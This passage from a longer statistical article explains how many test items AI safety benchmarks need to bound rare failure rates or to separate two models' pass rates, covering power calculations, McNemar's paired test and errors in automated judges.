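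The exact boundary depends on the chosen budget and acceptable rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, so the ceiling is feasible for short prompts but far too high for agent tasks that take hours. If the acceptable rate were zero instead of half the elevated rate, a clean result would need about half as many items to shift the odds by the same factor. Neither choice changes the basic pattern that a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many items.

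Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. When the possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, no failures in 520 trials gives 3.8 bits of evidence for the lower rate, and one failure gives 2.8. One failure still favours the lower rate because a model that fails 1% of the time would average about five failures in 520 trials. If the lower rate is half the higher, as it is here, a single failure favours the higher rate only when the higher rate is below 0.27%. It is stronger evidence than a clean result when the higher rate is below 0.13%, and about 26 times as strong when that rate is 0.01%.

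The paper states that "the mathematics is elementary" and traces it to the 1983 rule. Its contribution is to work out what developers may claim before they run a test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gave a similar warning, arguing that testing could not confirm the reliability expected of some critical software, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

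### Why a bound is easier than a comparison

Zero failures on 299 items is enough to bound one model's failure rate below 1%. By Kaur's calculation, showing that a model with a 0.5% failure rate is safer than one with a 1% rate takes 3,679 items per model for 80% power in a one-sided test. A two-sided test takes 4,670. The comparison has sampling error in both models' scores, whereas the bound compares one uncertain score with a fixed number.

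However, 299 items are enough only if the model passes every one, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of doing so. For the test to have an 80% chance of showing that this model's failure rate is below 1%, it would need about 1,950 items, with up to 12 failures allowed. On this fairer comparison, bounding a failure rate still takes fewer items per model, but by a factor of about two instead of twelve.

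### Are the trials independent, and is the scoring right?

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Kaur notes that similar prompts make a result with no failures more likely at any given failure rate, so the true bound is higher than the formula gives. The bound can also depend heavily on what is counted. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, a check for false alarms found none among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting components separately under different test conditions gives 0 of 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive.

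Human red-teamers adapt their attacks as they go, so a campaign of 100 prompts, each building on the last reply, counts as one trial. But one campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it reliably distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, that is 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is safe, as much as about 4,400 clean items provide at an elevated failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both groups, its failure would provide no evidence either way.

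Kaur's limit also applies only to the scoring rule used, because a stricter judge counts more replies as failures and so raises the rate that the test has to detect. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) attacked two older Llama models with the AdvBench requests and had eight automated judges score the same 1,040 replies. The attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. For one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, raising the cut-off from 3 to 5 lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

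The main danger with a clean result is that the judge missed some failures. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found 48 harmful ones. The classifier that comes with HarmBench missed 21 of these, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. If a judge misses failures at those rates, the upper bound on the true failure rate after zero detected failures in 500 items rises from 0.6% to 1.1% for the HarmBench classifier and 2.2% for the moderation tool. These corrections are rough because only one person labelled the replies. *Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) gives a more careful method. It estimates a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and adjusts the passing threshold to allow for them.

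### Rare failures in wide use

A failure rate just under the 0.6% bound would still mean nearly 6,000 failures in a million requests. For tasks with several steps, the risk also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that starts ten times at each of the four steps of a dangerous task and fails every time. They ask how many attempts at a step the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test, which the test can't show.

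Testers can use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare failure from fewer outputs than plain sampling needs. Plain sampling takes about a million outputs to estimate the probability of a 1-in-100,000 event reliably, because even that many contain only about ten such events (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). Importance sampling draws outputs from an altered process that produces the event more often, then weights each output to correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 plain ones for most of the harmful requests tested. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered the model's parameters and found that, in the settings they could check best, their method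 was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

Kaur accepts that the boundary would move if adaptive testing could find rare harms with fewer trials than the 1/p rule implies. Yang and colleagues' result is some evidence that it can, but they worked with small models and needed access to the weights. Their method also measures chance variation in what a model does, and doesn't estimate how often users will send a prompt that makes a harmful reply likely.

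Jones and colleagues address the variation between prompts. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply, even if none has appeared, and extrapolate from the ten highest estimates to a larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test and assume that users will send prompts of the same kind.

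## How many items does it take to separate two models two points apart?

Model A's two-point lead over B has sampling error from both scores. Someone who has only the two published percentages can't tell how those errors are related, so the usual choice is to treat them as independent. Variances of independent errors add, even when an analyst subtracts one score from the other:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

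For A and B, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0736/500 + 0.09/500) = 0.0181, or 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the true gap is 2 ± 3.5 points, so A could be anywhere from 1.5 points worse than B to 5.5 points better.

The matching test divides the gap by its standard error, which gives z = 1.1. A gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The p-value is about 0.27, so if A and B had the same true pass rate, chance would produce a gap of at least two points in either direction in about 27% of tests. Textbooks often calculate the standard error from the pooled pass rate, here 91%, because the test starts by assuming that both models have the same rate. This method also gives z = 1.1.

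The p-value of 0.27 is not the probability that the models are equal. To estimate the probability that one model is better than another, Bowyer and colleagues start with a uniform prior for each model's pass rate and calculate how often one rate is higher than the other, given the data. This method gives a probability of about 86% that A is better than B, which leaves about one chance in seven that B is better. A high p-value also doesn't show that two models are equally safe, which takes a different test.

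If both models answered the same 500 items, comparing their results item by item would usually be more precise, but this can't be done from the two percentages alone. Testing only B on more items has limited benefit, because A's margin of 2.4 points would remain even with an unlimited number of items for B.

### Overlapping intervals

Two models' pass rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common shortcut of checking for overlap can mislead. It gives the right answer for A and B, whose intervals overlap and whose gap is not significant. But suppose a third model, C, passes 440 of the 500 items (88%). Its interval, 85.2% to 90.8%, also overlaps A's, 89.6% to 94.4%, yet the four-point gap between them is significant (z = 2.1, p = 0.035).

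Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of their margins, which is 5.2 points for A and C. The difference is significant on the test when the gap exceeds the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which is 3.7 points. Any gap between 3.7 and 5.2 points would therefore be significant even though the intervals overlap. When the margins are equal and the intervals just fail to overlap, the p-value is about 0.006, so requiring that the intervals not overlap is much stricter than testing at the 5% level.

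*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the overlap rule among common misinterpretations. It also gives two rules that hold when the test and the intervals rest on the same assumptions. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, p is below 0.05. If one interval contains the other model's observed score, p is above 0.05. By the second rule, p is above 0.05 for A against B, because A's interval contains B's observed score of 90%. Neither rule applies to A against C, so that comparison needs the calculation.

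Some researchers print narrower intervals so that readers can judge a difference by whether the intervals overlap. *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure*, a review of pacemaker studies, gives 84% intervals as well as 95% ones, because 84% intervals that just fail to overlap correspond to a p-value of about 0.05 when the two standard errors are similar. If one standard error is four times the other, as in an example from Greenland and colleagues, the right level is about 89%.

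### Gaps between scores near 100%

The interval of 2 ± 3.5 points is a Wald interval, and it has the same weakness near 100% as the Wald interval for a single score. Suppose one model passes all 500 items and another passes 496. The perfect score contributes a standard error of zero, and the interval for the gap of 0.8 points runs from 0.02 to 1.6, which excludes zero. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.045. But if the models were equally safe, all four failures would fall on the same model about one time in eight.

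Robert Newcombe's method, from 1998, builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals. Write l₁ and u₁ for the lower and upper Wilson limits of the first model, l₂ and u₂ for those of the second, and d for the observed gap p̂₁ − p̂₂:

lower limit = d − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

upper limit = d + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

The lower limit of Newcombe's interval combines the distance from the first score down to its own lower limit with the distance from the second score up to its upper limit, because the true gap is smaller than the observed gap if the first score is too high or the second too low. For 500 passes against 496, the interval runs from −0.1 to 2.0 points, which includes zero. For A and B it runs from −1.6 to 5.6, almost the same as the Wald interval.

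In simulations of two independent models, Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small benchmarks, the Wald interval for the difference contained the true value far less often than it should. They regard Newcombe's interval as better but harder to program, and recommend a Bayesian interval. They also found that Fisher's exact test, which gave the p-value for zero failures against five, was too cautious on small samples. For A against B, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.32 instead of 0.27.

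### From two error rates to a number of items

A test comparing two models can find a gap between equally good models or miss a real one. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), a guide for heart surgeons, gives the conventional limits on these errors. The first should occur in at most 5% of tests of equally good models, and the second in at most 20% of tests where the gap is real. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real gap, so the second limit means at least 80% power.

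Each limit sets a distance, measured in standard errors of the difference. To keep false alarms at 5%, the test ignores any observed gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true gap in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% power, then, the true gap has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 cut-off:

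p₁ − p₂ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of items for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The first factor is about 7.85. For true pass rates of 90% and 92%, n is 7.85 × 0.1636/0.0004, or about 3,200 items per model. The 500-item benchmark is less than a sixth of that size.

Items per model for 80% power in a two-sided test:

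| Weaker model's pass rate | Stronger model two points higher | Stronger model one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 39,200 |
| 80% | 6,000 | 24,600 |
| 90% | 3,200 | 13,500 |
| 95% | 1,500 | 6,700 |
| 97% | 770 | 3,800 |

Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the difference between two models quadruples the sample needed to detect it. For pass rates near 100%, the increase is slightly more than fourfold, because the stronger model's results become more variable as its score drops towards the weaker one's. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more items, so separating pass rates of 90% and 92% then takes 4,300.

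The choice of test makes less difference. Hickey and colleagues give a version of the formula that uses the pooled rate for the false-alarm limit, which adds only about three items when comparing 90% with 92%. Fisher's exact test requires about 100 more items per model at a two-point gap, which is a small increase on 3,200 but a noticeable one on 770.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% in the system card. If those were the true rates, an 80% chance of detecting the gap would require about 2,400 independent requests per model, by the same formula.

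The planner also has to decide which gap is worth detecting. Hickey and colleagues leave this decision to clinicians, because it depends on what the difference would mean for patients. A two-point gap in how often models refuse harmless questions may not justify testing 3,200 items, but the same gap in how often they help with a dangerous request may well do so. The planner also needs a guess at the pass rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends taking it from a small pilot and adding a margin, because the pilot has sampling error too.

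### Why the number falls near 100%, and when that doesn't help

Distinguishing a model with a 50% pass rate from one with 52% takes about thirteen times as many items as distinguishing 97% from 99%. For a pass rate p, the variance of each item's result is p(1 − p), which is much smaller near 100%, so a gap of the same size is easier to distinguish from noise there.

But near the top of the scale, a two-point gap is a large relative difference in failure rates. A model that passes 97% of items fails three times as often as one that passes 99%. As models improve, developers are more likely to be looking for the failure rate to halve, from 2% to 1% or from 1% to 0.5%, so the gap they need to detect gets smaller too.

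Let f be the weaker model's failure rate and f/2 the stronger model's. When f is small, the two variances add up to about 1.5f and the squared gap is f²/4, so the formula becomes:

n ≈ 7.85 × 1.5f/(f²/4) ≈ 47/f

Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 items per model. A fall from 2% to 1% takes 2,300, and a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes 47,000. In each case, the weaker model fails between 43 and 47 items on average. Readers can use this number of failures to quickly check a claim that a new version has halved the failure rate. If the old version failed only ten items, a test of that size would probably have missed a real halving.

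### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

Benchmarks usually have a fixed number of items, so it is often more useful to calculate the gap a test can detect than the number of items it would need. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test of a given size detects with 80% power. It equals 2.8 standard errors of the difference.

Minimum detectable difference, in percentage points, when the stronger model's rate lies above the rate shown:

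| Items per model | Weaker model at 50% | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.3 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The entry for 250 items at 95% is rough, because the stronger model would fail only about two items. With 400 items, the size of HarmBench, the test is likely to separate a model with a 90% pass rate from a stronger one only if the stronger one passes at least about 95%.

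Some papers now publish their minimum detectable difference. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that work across a user's email, calendar and other apps, and recorded how often each one passed on private information it should have kept back. With 117 scenarios per agent, it reports a minimum detectable difference of 11.7 points at 80% power. The paper mostly emphasises much larger gaps. Leakage rates ranged from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

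However, 11.7 points is too small for a comparison of two independent scores. It matches the formula for comparing one score with a fixed number, which leaves out the second model's sampling error. Starting from a leakage rate of 65%, two independent samples of 117 could reliably detect a difference of about 16 points. The true figure may be lower because all the agents faced the same scenarios, but the published calculation doesn't take that into account. GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest leakage rate, at 18.8%, which was 5.1 points above the lowest. If the two scores are treated as independent, that gap has a z of 1.1, about the same as A's lead over B.

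Other papers express the detectable difference as Cohen's h, which puts pass rates on a stretched scale so that one formula works, at least approximately, for all of them:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, and n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/h²

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 200 items per group could detect an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.28, which is about the difference between 50% and 64%, or between 90% and 97%. A two-point difference, between 90% and 92%, has an h of only 0.07.

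### Significant results from small tests

If the true pass rates are 92% and 90%, a test with 500 items per model has about 20% power, meaning it misses the real difference about four times out of five. The true gap is 1.1 standard errors, but the observed gap has to reach 1.96 to be statistically significant, so the test detects the difference only when chance widens the gap by at least another 0.85 or so standard errors.

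In the one comparison in five that finds a significant difference, the observed gap must be at least 3.5 points, which is 1.8 times the true gap. Significant gaps would average about 4.5 points, or 2.3 times the true gap. Anyone who reports only significant differences will therefore exaggerate this one every time, even if every calculation is correct.

With 100 items per model, the power drops to 8%, and the observed gap has to be about four times the true gap to be significant. About one in eleven significant results would favour the worse model.

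Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) documented this problem in language research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. One of their examples, which is close to A and B, has a 500-item test, a true gap of two points, and two models that get the same result on 90% of the items. Using a statistical test that accounts for the shared items, they estimated the power at about 25% and the average exaggeration at a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

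Card and colleagues also examined GLUE, a collection of language tests that was popular at the time. For three of its tests, the average improvement that papers claimed was well below the minimum detectable difference. One of the three, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, had 1,725 items and a minimum detectable difference of about 1.6 points, but the average claimed gain was 0.6 points. The larger tests were better able to detect the gains that papers claimed. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test, so this estimate relies on a statistical model of how large the gains were and how often the models agreed.

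Those results are from 2020, and models and benchmarks have changed since, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found in 2026 that many published comparisons still draw finer distinctions than their data can support.

Power is most useful before a test. The 20% power for A and B assumes a true gap of exactly two points, but the true gap is unknown. Greenland and colleagues warn against calculating power from the observed gap afterwards, because this only restates the p-value. A gap with a p-value of 0.05 has an "observed power" of about 50%, whatever the size of the benchmark. The interval from −1.5 to 5.5 points is more informative because it shows which true gaps are compatible with the data.

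### Power of eight safety suites

Kaur calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and none reached 80%. Power ranged from 14.9% for the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest to 59.3% for a 2,100-item version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. HarmBench, with 400 items, had 18.7% power, and AdvBench, with 520, had 22.6%. Reaching 80% power in a two-sided test takes 4,670 items per model, more than eleven times as many as HarmBench has.

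Kaur estimated power by simulating each comparison 8,000 times and applying a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and requires a z of 1.645 instead of 1.96. This suits a developer who asks in advance whether a new version is safer than the old one. A ranking needs a two-sided test, because either model could turn out ahead. Someone who waits to see which score is higher and then runs a one-sided test in that direction will get false alarms 10% of the time instead of 5%. With a two-sided test, the power is about 13% for HarmBench and 15% for AdvBench, according to the bell-curve formula.

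The failure rates are assumptions too. Kaur took them from published estimates, which are scarce, and used the same ones for every suite, so the suites differ in the calculation only by their number of items. The suites also define failure differently, as an unnecessary refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts and as a wrong answer on SafetyBench. The figures therefore describe what a test of a given size could detect at a given failure rate, and they can't be used to rank the suites.

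The number of items needed depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. When Kaur raised the initial rate to 8% and again looked for a halving, this time to 4%, half of the suites had adequate power. Detecting that fall takes about 430 items per model in a one-sided test and 550 in a two-sided test, so AdvBench's 520 items are enough for the first and slightly too few for the second. Existing suites are about the right size to detect a halving when failures are this common, but detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would still take 3,200 items per model.

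### Is a small comparison worth running?

Card and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the pros and cons before running a comparison that is likely to be underpowered, and to expand or retire tests that have become too small. Hickey and colleagues report that some specialists in trial methods are more lenient and accept small studies because other researchers can combine the results later.

Combining results from several benchmarks would make it easier to separate A from B. If A scored 92% and B scored 90% on each of four 500-item benchmarks, no single result would be significant, but the 2,000 items together would give a z of 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03. This works only if the benchmarks are independent and the analyst includes every benchmark run on both models, not just those where A scored higher.

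Two tests of the same models can also appear to disagree when nothing has changed. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if a gap is real and two studies each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that only one will find a significant difference. At 20% power that chance is also 32%, but both studies miss the gap 64% of the time and both find it 4% of the time.

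## How much is gained by giving both models the same items?

If two models answer the same items, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of that sampling error cancels in the difference between them. The unpaired test, which gave p = 0.27 for A against B, does not account for this. A paired test does, but it requires a record of which items each model passed.

### Only discordant items separate the models

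Suppose that A and B answered the same 500 items, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 440 | 20 | 460 |
| A fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The models had the same result on 470 items. Those items show how hard the benchmark is, but they give no reason to prefer either model. The other 30 items are discordant, meaning that one model passed and the other failed. A passed 20 of them and B passed 10, which accounts for A's entire ten-item lead.

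The same two pass rates are consistent with many other tables. If B failed every item that A failed, the models share 40 failures and the discordant items split 10 to 0. If they share only 15 failures, the split is 35 to 25. With no shared failures, it is 50 to 40.

### McNemar's test

*Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gave the standard test for paired pass/fail data. Each model's pass rate is the share of items that both models pass plus the share that only it passes. If the two true pass rates are equal, each model is therefore equally likely to be the one that passes a discordant item (an item that only one model passes), and the discordant items behave like tosses of a fair coin.

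The exact form of the test asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. Write b for the number of items that only A passes and c for the number that only B passes. The p-value is twice the probability of getting the smaller of b and c, or fewer, heads in b + c tosses:

- For a split of 10 to 0, it is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.002.
- For 20 to 10, the chance of 10 or fewer heads in 30 tosses is 4.9%, so p = 0.10.
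- For 35 to 25, the chance of 25 or fewer heads in 60 tosses is 12.3%, so p = 0.25.

So a two-point lead is strong evidence in the first case but could easily be noise in the third. With a lead of ten items, the exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at most 20 items are discordant.

The total number of items does not enter the calculation. If the benchmark had 4,500 more items and both models passed them all, a split of 20 to 10 would still give p = 0.10, although the gap would shrink to 0.2 points. A test with fewer than six discordant items cannot reach the 5% level, because even a split of 5 to 0 gives p = 0.0625. Fisher's test gave almost the same p-value for zero failures against five.

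The approximate form replaces the coin tosses with a bell curve. If the coin is fair, b − c has an average of zero and a variance of b + c, so:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

For the three splits, z is 3.2, 1.8 and 1.3, and the p-values are 0.002, 0.07 and 0.20. The last two p-values are noticeably lower than the exact ones.

Textbooks traditionally advise the exact test for small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against it altogether. The paper calculates how often the exact and approximate tests raise a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's false-alarm rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses real differences that a better-calibrated test would find. The approximate test's rate averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%.

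Their preferred compromise is the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the scenarios they tested. In one of their examples, 65 of 161 cancer patients had a complete response before a further treatment and 75 had one afterwards, because 16 patients gained a complete response and 6 lost one. The exact p-value is 0.053, the approximate one 0.033 and the mid-p value 0.035. For A and B, with a split of 20 to 10, the mid-p value is 0.07, and no version of the test finds a significant difference.

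### The paired standard error

A test gives a p-value, but a reader also needs to know how large the gap might be. Score each item +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if the models agree. The average of these scores is the gap between the pass rates, (b − c)/n. The average of their squares is the discordant share, (b + c)/n. The variance is the second minus the square of the first, so:

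paired standard error = √([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n)

For a split of 20 to 10, this is √((0.06 − 0.0004)/500) = 0.0109, or 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 points for the unpaired formula.

The variance of a difference between two related quantities shows where the saving comes from:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how far the two results rise and fall together. For pass-or-fail results, it is the share of items that both models pass, minus the share they would both pass if their results were unrelated. Here it is 0.88 − 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.052. The two variances add up to 0.1636, and subtracting twice the covariance, 0.104, leaves 0.0596, the same figure as before. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which is 0.64.

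| Discordant items, A to B | Correlation | Exact p | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.6 points | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| 20 to 10 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 1.1 points | −0.1 to 4.1 |
| 35 to 25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.5 points | −1.0 to 5.0 |
| 46 to 36 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.8 points | −1.5 to 5.5 |

In the last row, the models share four failures, as many as they would share on average if their results were unrelated, and the interval is the same as the unpaired one.

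These are Wald intervals, so they too are unreliable on small tests. In simulations of paired benchmarks with up to 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true gap less often than their stated confidence level when there were few items. They recommend a Bayesian interval that allows for the correlation between the two models' results, but consider a simpler Bayesian interval that ignores the correlation a reasonable substitute.

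### How many shared items does a two-point gap take?

Planning a paired test requires a guess at the discordant share as well as the gap. Write ψ for the discordant share and δ for the gap. A formula that Robert Connor published in 1987, which the statistics company Zarathu sets out in code, gives the number of shared items for 80% power:

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))²/δ²

One term limits false alarms and uses ψ, the variance the scores would have if the models were equal. The other limits missed differences and uses ψ − δ², the variance of the scores when the gap is real.

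For a two-point gap, the formula gives about 1,200 items if 6% are discordant and 2,350 if 12% are, compared with 3,200 items per model for the unpaired test. On the 500-item benchmark, pairing raises the power to detect a true two-point gap from 20% to about 45% if 6% of items are discordant, but only to 25% if 12% are. The smallest gap that 500 items can reliably detect falls from 4.7 points to about 3.0 with 6% discordant and 4.3 with 12%.

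Other formulas give slightly different numbers. The documentation for the statistics program SAS describes one by Olli Miettinen as slightly more accurate than Connor's, but says it tends to underestimate the number of items needed. Uncertainty about the discordant share affects that number much more. If a pilot of 100 items finds six discordant ones, the Wilson interval for the share runs from 2.8% to 12.5%, and the number of items required could be from about 540 to 2,450.

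### Miller's formula

Connor's formula covers one pass-or-fail result per model and item. Miller gives a more general one, which also handles partial credit and several runs per item:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances from randomness in each model's replies to the same item, averaged over the items. ω² is the variance across items of the gap between the models' average scores. It already includes the covariance, so it is small when the same items are hard for both models. Extra runs reduce the σ² terms but don't change ω².

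With one run per item and pass-or-fail scoring, the three terms in the bracket add up to the variance of the item scores in the paired test. For A and B with 6% discordant items, this variance is 0.0596, and the formula gives about 1,170 items, almost the same as Connor's.

Miller's worked example is a multiple-choice test scored by the probability that each model gives to the right answer. This scoring removes the randomness of single replies, so both σ² terms are zero. He assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. He puts ω² at 1/9 and finds that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 items, so he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

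The value 1/9 is an arithmetic error. A correlation of 0.5 makes the covariance 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and the formula gives 727 items. The published answer of 969 would be right for a correlation of one third. Pairing halves the variance in this example, instead of cutting it by a third as stated in the paper. With the corrected variance, a two-point gap requires about 1,635 items, so 1,000 would be too few.

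Miller's second example uses a test with 198 items and adds reply randomness of 1/6 for each model. Running each item ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the corrected ω², the figures are about 12.9 and 6.8.

### A paired test of agent safety

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's exact test to check whether a protective software layer made AI agents safer. It tested five models in three settings, and in each of the 15 combinations the model faced the same 70 attack tasks with and without the layer. The failure rate fell significantly in 13 of the combinations.

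Both exceptions involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which without protection failed only two of the 70 tasks in one setting (2.9%) and one in the other (1.4%). Even a perfect defence could not have produced a significant result, since a split of 2 to 0 gives p = 0.5. Seventy tasks are too few to measure an improvement in a model that fails this rarely, so these two results are little evidence of whether the layer works for Sonnet 4.6.

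Pairing made the difference statistically significant at the 5% level in at least one comparison. GLM-5 failed 15 of the 70 finance tasks without the layer and seven with it. It failed 10 tasks only without the layer and two only with it, which gives a p-value of 0.039. If the two sets of results had come from different tasks, the same failure rates would have given a p-value of about 0.06.

Across all the cells, the layer stopped 385 attacks that succeeded without it, while 11 attacks succeeded only with it. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ for this split. That calculation treats the 1,050 pairs as independent, but all five models faced the same 210 tasks, so it overstates the evidence. The split is still lopsided enough that the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

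Their evidence on usefulness is weaker. Average success on harmless tasks fell by 3.3 points, from 83.1% to 79.8%. They attribute the modest losses in individual cells to sampling noise because the intervals with and without the layer overlap in all 15 cells. But each cell had only 30 harmless tasks, far too few to detect a 3.3-point loss, and checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor test for paired data. A paired analysis of all 450 results, grouped by task, would have been more informative.

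### When pairing helps little

Pairing gains little when models fail on different items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which frames of a long video to show a model before it answers questions. The same statistics apply to safety benchmarks. On 900 shared questions, the best selection method scored 1.9 points above evenly spaced frames, with an exact p-value of 0.27. The published interval, −1.2 to 5.0 points, implies that only one of the two methods led to a correct answer on about 200 of the questions. At that rate, reliably detecting a 1.9-point gap would take nearly 5,000 questions.

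Another method led evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points on the full set of 900 questions. On an initial set of 200, it had led by 3.5 points. The two methods had different results on 37 of those questions, 22 in its favor and 15 against. The minimum detectable difference for that comparison was 8.5 points. When Lin drew random sets of 200 from the full set, the method trailed in 36% of them.

Randomness in the replies also limits the gain, because it varies independently between the two models. If the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, two copies of the same model, each run once, would get different results on a third of them, even though each item is equally hard for both. Pairing would then reduce the variance of the gap between their pass rates by only a third.

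Pairing helps less when pass rates are near 100%, because the models have few failures to share. For pass rates of 90% and 92%, pairing reduces the number of items needed for 80% power from 3,200 to about 390 in the best case, where the weaker model fails every item that the stronger one fails. For 97% and 99%, the number falls from 770 to 390 at best. If the stronger model never fails, every failure of the weaker one is discordant, and pairing gains nothing.

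If the models share fewer failures than chance would produce, the covariance is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one. For A and B, this would require fewer than four shared failures, and in the worst case, with none, the paired standard error would be about 5% larger. The paired standard error is still the right one for shared items, because the unpaired formula would understate the error in this case.

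In some safety tests, an attacker adapts each prompt to the model's last reply, so different models receive different prompts. A paired analysis could still treat the attacker's starting goal as the item if every model faced the same goals under the same rules.

### Why percentages are not enough

A reader who knows only that A passed 92% and B 90% of the same 500 items can't run McNemar's test, because anywhere from 10 to 90 items could be discordant. The exact p-value could therefore be anything from 0.002 to about 0.34. The two pass rates alone are also not enough to calculate a sample size with *power pairedproportions*, a command in the statistics program Stata. According to its manual page, a user must enter either the two discordant shares or the two pass rates together with their correlation.

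The pass rates do set a minimum for z. The number of discordant items can't exceed the two models' combined failures, so z is at least the difference in failures divided by the square root of their sum. For A and B, that minimum is only 10/√90, or 1.1. For A and model C, which failed 60 of the 500 items, it is 20/√100, or 2.0, so if both answered the same items, A's four-point lead is significant on the approximate test however their failures overlap.

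Developers could close the gap with very little extra data. Miller asks them to publish the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation for each pair of models. With the correlation, readers can calculate the paired standard error from the two ordinary ones:

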